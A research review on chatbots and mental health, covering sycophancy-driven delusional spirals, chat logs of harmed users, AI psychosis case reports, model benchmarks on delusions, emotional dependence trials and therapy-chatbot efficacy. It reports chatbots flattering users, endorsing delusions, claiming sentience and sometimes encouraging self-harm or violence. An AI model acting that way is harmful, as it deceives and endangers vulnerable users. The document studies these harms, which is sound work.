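Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of a user who applies Bayes' rule without error. The user starts out 50–50 between a truth and a falsehood, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, which is more likely to be the one they currently favour.
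2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, even if the claim is false.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. In those fully sycophantic conversations, the replies contained no real information, so they amplified whichever opinion the user voiced first.

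Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. The first limited the chatbot to true facts, but it still misled some users by choosing facts that suited their beliefs. In the second, users knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. They went wrong much less often, but when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot. When the share was higher, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

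The model leaves out a lot that would protect a real person. In the model, the chatbot is the user's only source of information, whereas the man with the suspicion could talk to a colleague. Most delusions also start out far less plausible than 50–50. Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were rarer when the user's starting belief in the falsehood was lower, although sycophancy still increased them. The danger to the warned user is also small. Probability theory limits this user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers equally likely. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a very small increase in risk could affect many people when a product has a billion users.

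They also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. That is plausible but doesn't quite follow, since a stubborn person who ignores chatbots is less rational than the ideal reasoner but safer. The model does show that a chatbot's agreement can mislead a user who is neither foolish nor ill.

### What delusional users and chatbots wrote to each other

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and every log contained signs of delusional thinking. Where the researchers knew which model a person had used, it was usually GPT-4o. They had a language model label all 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. Its labels matched the majority judgment of human reviewers about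 78% of the time on a sample that both checked.

Nearly half of the logs involved pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and the same number involved the idea that the AI was sentient. The chatbots often encouraged these beliefs. They described users or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%.

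The paper's best-known finding, that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic (the figure is above 80% elsewhere in the paper), is less informative because it counts some things that good therapists do all the time. One of the most common behaviours in that category, found in 36.3% of messages, was summarising what the user had said. That is close to Linehan's second level of validation, and very different from telling someone that they have made a historic discovery.

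The researchers also checked by hand the messages in which people expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. After the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, chatbots acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 messages about violence, they discouraged it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% in others. Overall, the chatbots validated feelings more reliably than they opposed dangerous actions.

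These people volunteered because they felt harmed, and the study has no comparison group. Some users may have had equally long and flattering conversations without becoming deluded.

### Who was leading whom?

Mehta and colleagues tested the feedback loop by comparing two statistical models of the chat logs of 19 such users. In one, the user and the chatbot influenced each other. In the other, the chatbot echoed the user's delusions without affecting them. The two-way model fitted the data much better.

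The table converts their results into odds. The middle column shows how much previous delusional messages typically raised the odds that the next message would endorse a delusion. The last column shows how quickly a single message's influence halved.

| Influence | Typical effect on the odds | Turns until the influence halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | ×1.3 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | ×1.5 | 0.8 |
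| User on their own later messages | ×1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | ×3.0 | 2.5 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded fast, so its average was low. The chatbot's own earlier responses had the largest influence, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. If this is right, developers need to test both whether a chatbot resists a delusional user and whether it can recover after endorsing a delusion.

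Better prediction does not prove causation. Suppose a man is sleeping less each night and becoming more unwell. His messages will grow more delusional, and so will the replies of a chatbot that mirrors him. The earlier replies could help predict his later messages without having affected him. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that deliberately reinforcing people's delusions to test for causation would be unethical.

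### Did the illness come first?

Clinicians and journalists have begun to use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or worsen during intense chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Chatbots may not be the cause, because people who are already becoming ill may turn to them and would have become just as ill anyway. People have built new technology into their delusions for at least a century. Early psychosis can also make someone sleepless and withdrawn, which could lead them to talk to a chatbot late at night.

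Individual cases rarely rule out other causes. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes that she had several risk factors. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, she recovered with treatment but relapsed three months later, after going back to the chatbot and losing sleep while travelling. The chatbot may have contributed to the relapse, but the timing fits sleep loss equally well.

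Other reports have similar complications. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had set off his mania. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her chats began three months before she reached hospital, but by the time she arrived she also had a fever and total insomnia. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) report on a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started medication weeks before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

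Health records give some idea of how often clinicians notice the problem. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, including 11 with delusions, and 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks many more harmful cases have gone undetected, but the university stresses that the study doesn't show that chatbot use caused the harm.

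*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The hospital had given mental health care to 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A preprint of the study counted 28 with AI psychosis, or roughly one in 7,700. This study and the Danish one probably missed many cases, because doctors didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Another 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot, so a delusion about AI is not by itself evidence that a chatbot caused it.

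Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a higher share than among the other patients the team examined. Chatbots may help bring on psychosis in people who had never had it. But the share could also be higher because people in a first episode use chatbots more, or because their doctors take a fuller history.

Many of these people probably turned to a chatbot because they were already ill, but it could still have made them worse by confirming their delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose such a mechanism, in which a user's vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy. The chat logs, the case reports and what therapists know about delusions make it likely that chatbots worsen some existing delusions. There is much less evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise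 have stayed well. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes more cautiously that the reports so far can't establish either effect.

### How newer models respond to delusions

Researchers can measure how often chatbots go along with delusions, even if their effect on users is unclear. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used simulated conversations of 12 steps and found that models tended to perpetuate delusions and did too little to keep users safe. Later tests are longer or use real conversations.

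In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the real logs to newer models. Each model saw up to 20 messages of a conversation, including the original chatbot's replies, and wrote the next reply. Another language model then checked that reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The table shows how often several models' replies contained any such behaviour.

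| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

The original replies scored 86%, but the researchers had picked the worst passages. That is why GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, did better on the rerun than in the original logs. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would see such replies. OpenAI's models had improved a lot by GPT-5.4, though GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

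When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation. A safety test that consists of one alarming message will miss this increase.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect a slow decline. Each of 15 models received the same series of daily messages for 30 days, from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and gradually becoming psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never recognised that he might be ill. As he got worse, they explained less and comforted him more. This is the clearest example of misplaced warmth in these tests, because the models responded to his distress without questioning the beliefs that caused it.

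Recognising the problem didn't guarantee a good response. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised the possibility of illness on day 7, but never suggested that the man take a break from talking to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and on almost every day afterwards. Sterna and colleagues consider that premature, and a real user might have moved to a chatbot that asked fewer questions. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

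*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing and acting. When asked to rate a user's distress late in a conversation, models recognised it almost as reliably in deluded users as in others. Yet some smaller open-source models largely stopped intervening when the distress came with a delusion. Among the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed safe but was more dismissive than GPT-5.5, which more often managed what the paper calls "non-collusive empathy". Therapists use much the same skill when they validate a man's fear but not his belief about the water.

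### Can chatbots also correct false beliefs?

A chatbot can also persuade people to doubt a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory using evidence that addressed those reasons. Others talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average among those who discussed it, and the effect lasted at least two months.

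By responding to the particulars of someone's belief, a chatbot can evidently weaken or strengthen it, depending on its goal. The chatbot in this experiment was told to disagree, unlike an ordinary assistant. The participants had also agreed to discuss their reasons, and most kept believing to some extent. Someone with a delusion is likely to be harder to persuade. Therapists find that contradicting such patients often fails, so a chatbot that argued like this might only drive them away.

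## Do people become emotionally dependent on supportive AI?

Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, who had exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with their chatbots. Those were extreme cases, but someone can come to need a chatbot without holding any false beliefs. In experiments, a month of short daily conversations with a friendly chatbot made people somewhat more attached to it. Researchers know much less about how many users would struggle to stop using a chatbot, or would give up other company for it.

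### When patients depend on their therapists

Some dependence is a normal part of therapy. The psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that adults, like children, explore more confidently if they have a secure base, someone to return to when they feel threatened. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, a study of day patients with depression, starts from this idea. A woman who has just left a violent partner may spend the week waiting for her Thursday appointment. If six months later she is ringing her sister again and sometimes can't think what to raise on Thursday, depending on the therapist has probably helped her.

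*Patients' care dependency in mental health care* found in a survey that patients who depended more on their care tended to be happier with their therapists, but also had worse symptoms and were more demoralised. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether dependence demoralises people or whether people who are more ill need more help.

Dependence counts as an adverse effect when it leaves the patient less able to manage alone. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, a few clinicians described patients who had improved in other ways but lost independence, and they thought this was a particular risk in long treatments. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* found that inpatients with chronic depression who reported dependence on their therapist responded less well to treatment. But 61.4% of the patients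 had a personality disorder, which could explain both the dependence and the poorer results.

Therapists limit dependence partly through how they arrange treatment. A session usually lasts about 50 minutes, and most therapists restrict contact between sessions. Dialectical behaviour therapy is unusual in inviting patients to phone for help with a skill, but patients can't make these calls in the 24 hours after they harm themselves, so that extra attention doesn't reward self-harm. In a short course of therapy, the therapist and patient know the number of sessions from the start. In a longer one, the therapist normally raises the ending well in advance, may space out the last sessions, and talks with the patient about any sadness or anger at parting.

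A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of most of this. It is available at any hour for as long as the user likes, and nobody has agreed what the conversations are meant to achieve or when they will have achieved it. If the relationship ends, the company often decides when, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that users may be unprepared for such a loss and may grieve, and notes that distress may be an expected response. A therapist who charges by the hour also has a financial reason to keep patients, but has a professional duty to stop treating people who no longer need treatment.

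### Two trials that lasted a month

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an engaging voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

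None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. An earlier version of the paper described some effects of voice and topic, but the revised analysis does not support them. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, and the trial would have recorded the same pattern if people had talked to ChatGPT for longer because they were already lonely.

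In a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If dependence is concentrated in the same small group, an average across all users will barely show it.

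Everyone in the OpenAI trial used much the same model, so it couldn't show what happens when a chatbot tries harder to befriend people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested that directly. They identified a pattern in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had experiences and showing an interest in the user. Adding or subtracting this pattern made the model more or less relationship-seeking. If *h* stands for the model's internal state and *v* for the pattern, the adjusted state is

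h + λv

where λ sets the dose. The researchers made five versions, from a cold and formal one (λ = −1) to a very forward one (λ = +1).

They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. The table compares people given the relationship-seeking versions with those given the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

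| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | +0.2 (not significant) |

Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, so its behaviour caused these differences. The effects are mostly small and peaked at a moderate dose of λ = 0.5. People found the most forward version less appealing. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaves like their chatbot at about λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

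At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the difference was only four points. Sadness at the end of conversations, which suggests attachment, grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that a pleasant routine was ending.

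Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something after they have stopped liking it. The percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers sorted everyone by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so random ups and downs would put a fair number of people in this group. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into the group. When the conversations were also about personal matters, there was one more for every 11 people.

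The trial also randomly assigned conversation topics. People who discussed emotional and personal matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed British politics, by 8.6 points. After a month, their emotional health was also slightly worse than that of the politics group (by 0.06 standard deviations). They may have missed a benefit rather than been hurt by the conversations. Compared with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed their feelings had not changed. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

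### People who confide in AI companions

Neither trial recruited people who had already chosen an AI for company. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Only 11.8% of the participants said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

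People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than those who used the service for other reasons. The gap was wider among people more willing to confide in the chatbot. This second finding attracted the most attention because confiding in another person usually goes with feeling better. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" (Stanford University, 2026).

The study can't show that confiding in a chatbot did any damage, because nobody was assigned to do it. Many people may have confided because they were already in trouble. In the 4,664 chat sessions that 237 participants shared, 60.8% of the conversations where people disclosed a lot involved emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The result also depended on how companionship was identified. Confiding no longer made a significant difference when the researchers used people's descriptions of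 the relationship instead of their stated main reason for using the chatbot.

People who used chatbots more intensively overall also tended to report higher well-being, though this didn't hold for those who mainly wanted companionship. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it made up for the lack of close relationships.

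### Does loneliness come first?

Following people over time should help separate cause from effect, though not completely. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to be intensive users at the end too, and intensive users at the end spent less time with other people and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company.

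The proposed effect is very small. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through reduced time with others. The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who has fallen out with friends will see less of them, feel worse and perhaps use a chatbot more, without the chatbot having caused any of it. The intensity of chatbot use in the first survey didn't directly predict well-being a year later.

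In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, psychologists Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, four times over a year according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions from it.

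The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The finding about people with few close ties and the study of Chinese adolescents are consistent with this, as are the trials. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking AI had no significant effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, and Ibrahim and colleagues found only a slight difference in social satisfaction after three weeks with a sycophantic AI.

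These trials involved short conversations, though, so they can't rule out harm to someone who spends four hours a night with an AI companion. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to do that, but they could randomly assign some existing heavy users to cut down for a month and see whether those users became less lonely than the rest.

### Companions that relieve loneliness

Many users say that AI companions make them less lonely, and some studies support this. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes interviews with 21 users of the companion app Replika, who said that their AI friends were always available and eased their loneliness, but that the app could become addictive. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* cites a study in which some students felt supported and less lonely after using a chatbot, though it also raised concerns about over-reliance.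 Zhang and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and colleagues, among others, as evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness and make people feel heard.

People can feel less lonely after a conversation and still be just as lonely a month later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood improved more after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than to a colder one, but the advantage shrank over the month, and emotional health at the end was no better. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research based on social media posts and users' own accounts, which also raises the possibility that distress follows early comfort.

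What the chatbot is compared with also matters. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of first-year university students, some of whom texted every day with a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend. Their loneliness didn't fall, while students paired with a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely. That is a good reason for a university to introduce new students to each other, but it is less helpful to someone who is housebound or awake at four in the morning and may have no one else to talk to.

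### Is it attachment or addiction?

Researchers who accept these findings still disagree about what to call them. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists. According to Shen (2026), they object that there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or can't function normally. A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* likewise finds that the studies do not establish either true attachment or behavioural addiction.

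*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that some researchers have taken their criteria from work on problematic internet use, social media and gaming. A questionnaire based on these criteria will give some people high scores even if the disorder does not exist. For example, someone who agrees with "I think about it when I'm not using it" might have a compulsion, or might be a novelist using a chatbot to plan a book. Problematic AI use has no official diagnosis. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns that its dependence score is neither a diagnosis nor an estimate of how common the problem is.

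*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed "light to moderate dependence". A category that broad probably describes normal use more than a disorder.

The word "attachment" raises a similar difficulty. In Bowlby's theory, an attachment figure is someone a person seeks out when frightened, feels safer with, and protests at losing. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a conversation, which captures part of that protest. They also let people say goodbye to the AI when the study ended, and 44% did. But this may have been politeness, since people also say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones.

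The evidence of attachment is stronger among people who have chosen an AI companion. Harvard University describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Some users have reported distress that resembles grief after companies altered or withdrew their companions, though *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, stresses that this research shows associations rather than causes. People also grieve the loss of healthy relationships, so grief at losing a companion doesn't prove that the relationship was unhealthy.

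Those who think addiction is the right word rely mainly on users' own accounts. Researchers at the University of British Columbia examined 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), they compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. They found three main patterns: role-play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless questions and answers. Only the second is clearly emotional dependence. Dongwook Yoon, the senior author, says that AI addiction is a growing problem and that some companies' design decisions contribute to it.

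The posts can't show how common the problem is because the researchers looked for people who already thought they had it. The year-long Character.AI study gives some idea of how easily ordinary users stop. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had mainly wanted companionship were no less likely to stop than the others. Heavy users were more likely to continue, which could reflect dependence or just enjoyment.

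Sceptics are right that chatbot addiction is not an established disorder. Shen argues that it would be wrong to treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but that real problems could also go undiagnosed. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled an app five times needs help, whether or not researchers classify the problem as an addiction.

### Which reliance is unhealthy?

Time spent with an AI is a poor guide to emotional dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with the same amount of use may be using AI for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, reports that the same systems led to good, neutral and bad outcomes depending on the user's existing emotional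 state.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes looking instead at flexibility, meaning whether a person can adapt when the chatbot changes or is unavailable. A strong bond may do someone good, and being upset when it ends is understandable. The concern is for people who repeatedly can't adapt and whose distress lasts or interferes with daily life.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it and may be happy to depend on Claude for that. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also encouraging other good sources of support in the person's life.

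This test is appealing because it doesn't require a company to decide how much human contact is enough. Suppose a man who can't leave his house talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. He has thought about it, prefers it to television and still phones his daughter on Sundays. A rule based on hours would flag him, and a rule based on how few people he sees might too, but flagging him wouldn't give him a better alternative.

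But reliance can change what a person endorses. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a relationship-seeking AI became keener on future AI companionship and more inclined to see their chatbot as a friend. Someone who approves of such a relationship after a year may do so partly because the relationship changed their preferences. We could avoid this problem by asking whether they would have approved before it began, but that test would also rule out most friendships and marriages, which change people's preferences too.

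People also can't reflect on experiences they never had. Most of the men who had counsellors in the Cambridge-Somerville study would presumably have endorsed the friendship, although it brought them no measurable benefit. A better standard is what a person would endorse if they knew all the facts, but nobody can apply it in the middle of a conversation, and a chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on.

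The test can fail in the other direction when people are ashamed of something harmless. A widower might say he shouldn't talk to a machine about his wife, even though he has slept better and seen more of his neighbours since he started.

It is therefore safer to combine the person's own view with evidence that is easier to check. The student whose friends went quiet might sincerely say that she is happy talking to a chatbot every night. If she also keeps turning down invitations and can't cut back on the chatbot, her word alone shouldn't rule out dependence.

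## Does supportive AI leave people better or worse off overall?

An assistant could make some users dependent or strengthen some people's delusions and still do more good than harm. Trials of chatbots built for therapy suggest a small average benefit for depression over a few weeks. There is very little evidence either way about the general-purpose assistants that most people use.

### What the trials found

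In the best-known trial, researchers at Dartmouth College recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to test a chatbot called Therabot. About half could use it for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression.

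That figure compares people with their own starting scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, found that Therabot users improved more than controls in all three groups of patients, after both four and eight weeks. The users also felt a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients report with therapists. But people on a waiting list get no attention and know they aren't being treated, which can make almost any treatment look good. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial in which the control group also gets something to do.

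Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people given Therabot. The trial therefore can't show how Therabot would have done unsupervised.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to an ordinary assistant (ChatGPT) or to no chatbot for three weeks. The ChatGPT group was asked to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure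 of depression.

These improvements are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians commonly treat as meaningful. The ChatGPT result came from an exploratory analysis, and more than a third of each group didn't complete the final survey. Still, the result is a tentative sign that a general-purpose assistant can ease low mood about as well as an app designed to do so.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* had a less encouraging result. It tested Wysa, a mental health chatbot, on patients in London waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. After 12 weeks, average depression scores had changed by 2.62 points in the Wysa group and 2.59 in the control group. Only 76 people took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial may have missed a modest effect.

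*The Unproven Cure*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes a meta-analysis by Sohn and colleagues of 39 randomised trials. The meta-analysis found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 standard deviations, a little under two points on the PHQ-9, and anxiety by 0.28. But 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they had a chatbot, and there were signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

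Other meta-analyses agree about depression but not about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression and practically none in anxiety (0.03). Many of the trials in this field tested older chatbots that follow a script or choose from prepared replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* separately analyzed chatbots that generate their own replies and found no statistically significant effect on young people's depression, though the effect may have been large.

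It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

### Did anyone get worse?

The main results of these trials are averages, which can improve even if some people get worse. No trial of a general-purpose assistant appears to have reported how many users got worse. The month-long ChatGPT trial described earlier measured loneliness and dependence rather than symptoms, and Kuta and colleagues report average scores.

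Kuta and colleagues state that there were no safety incidents or adverse events. But adverse events include those unrelated to the treatment, and it would be surprising if none of 147 adults had even a cold in three weeks. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial of a self-help book and a digital course for anxious students, monitored harm more closely and recorded fevers, colds and spells of low mood in every group. After three months, the deterioration rate was 10.9 percentage points lower with the book than on the waiting list and 9.4 points lower with the course, although chance could explain both differences. Chatbot trials could also report minor adverse events and compare deterioration rates.

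The trial by Kuta and colleagues was so small that even a careful count of the people who got worse would have settled little. If people had deteriorated at the rates found in trials of therapy for depression, about two of the 36 ChatGPT users who finished would have got worse, compared with three or four of the 28 controls.

Safety arrangements also varied. Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's own safeguards, while the therapy app directed people to helplines if it detected signs of a crisis. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study without a control group, 8% of participants set off an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. People who write the same things to an assistant at home usually have no such team reviewing their messages.

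### A long list of possible harms

In August 2026, Alexander Diel and colleagues published *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They found 119 papers and listed 22 types of harm, all drawn from 32 papers of theory, opinion or general discussion. The list includes emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions, but also breaches of privacy and, in one paper, confusion from having too many chatbots to choose from.

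In their review, Diel and colleagues say nobody knows how often most of these harms occur or how much they affect users. Of the 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested chatbots' replies to written scenarios. Such tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer, but a real user might ignore it. The review found no research on whether sycophancy changes users' symptoms. Its strongest evidence of harm was instead that people's performance declined after they had handed mental work to a chatbot.

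The review deliberately excluded papers about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, and Diel and colleagues warn against reading it that way. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reaches a compatible conclusion about dependence and about chatbots displacing other company. Researchers have documented these harms in some groups of users, but have not measured how much of this harm chatbots cause in the population.

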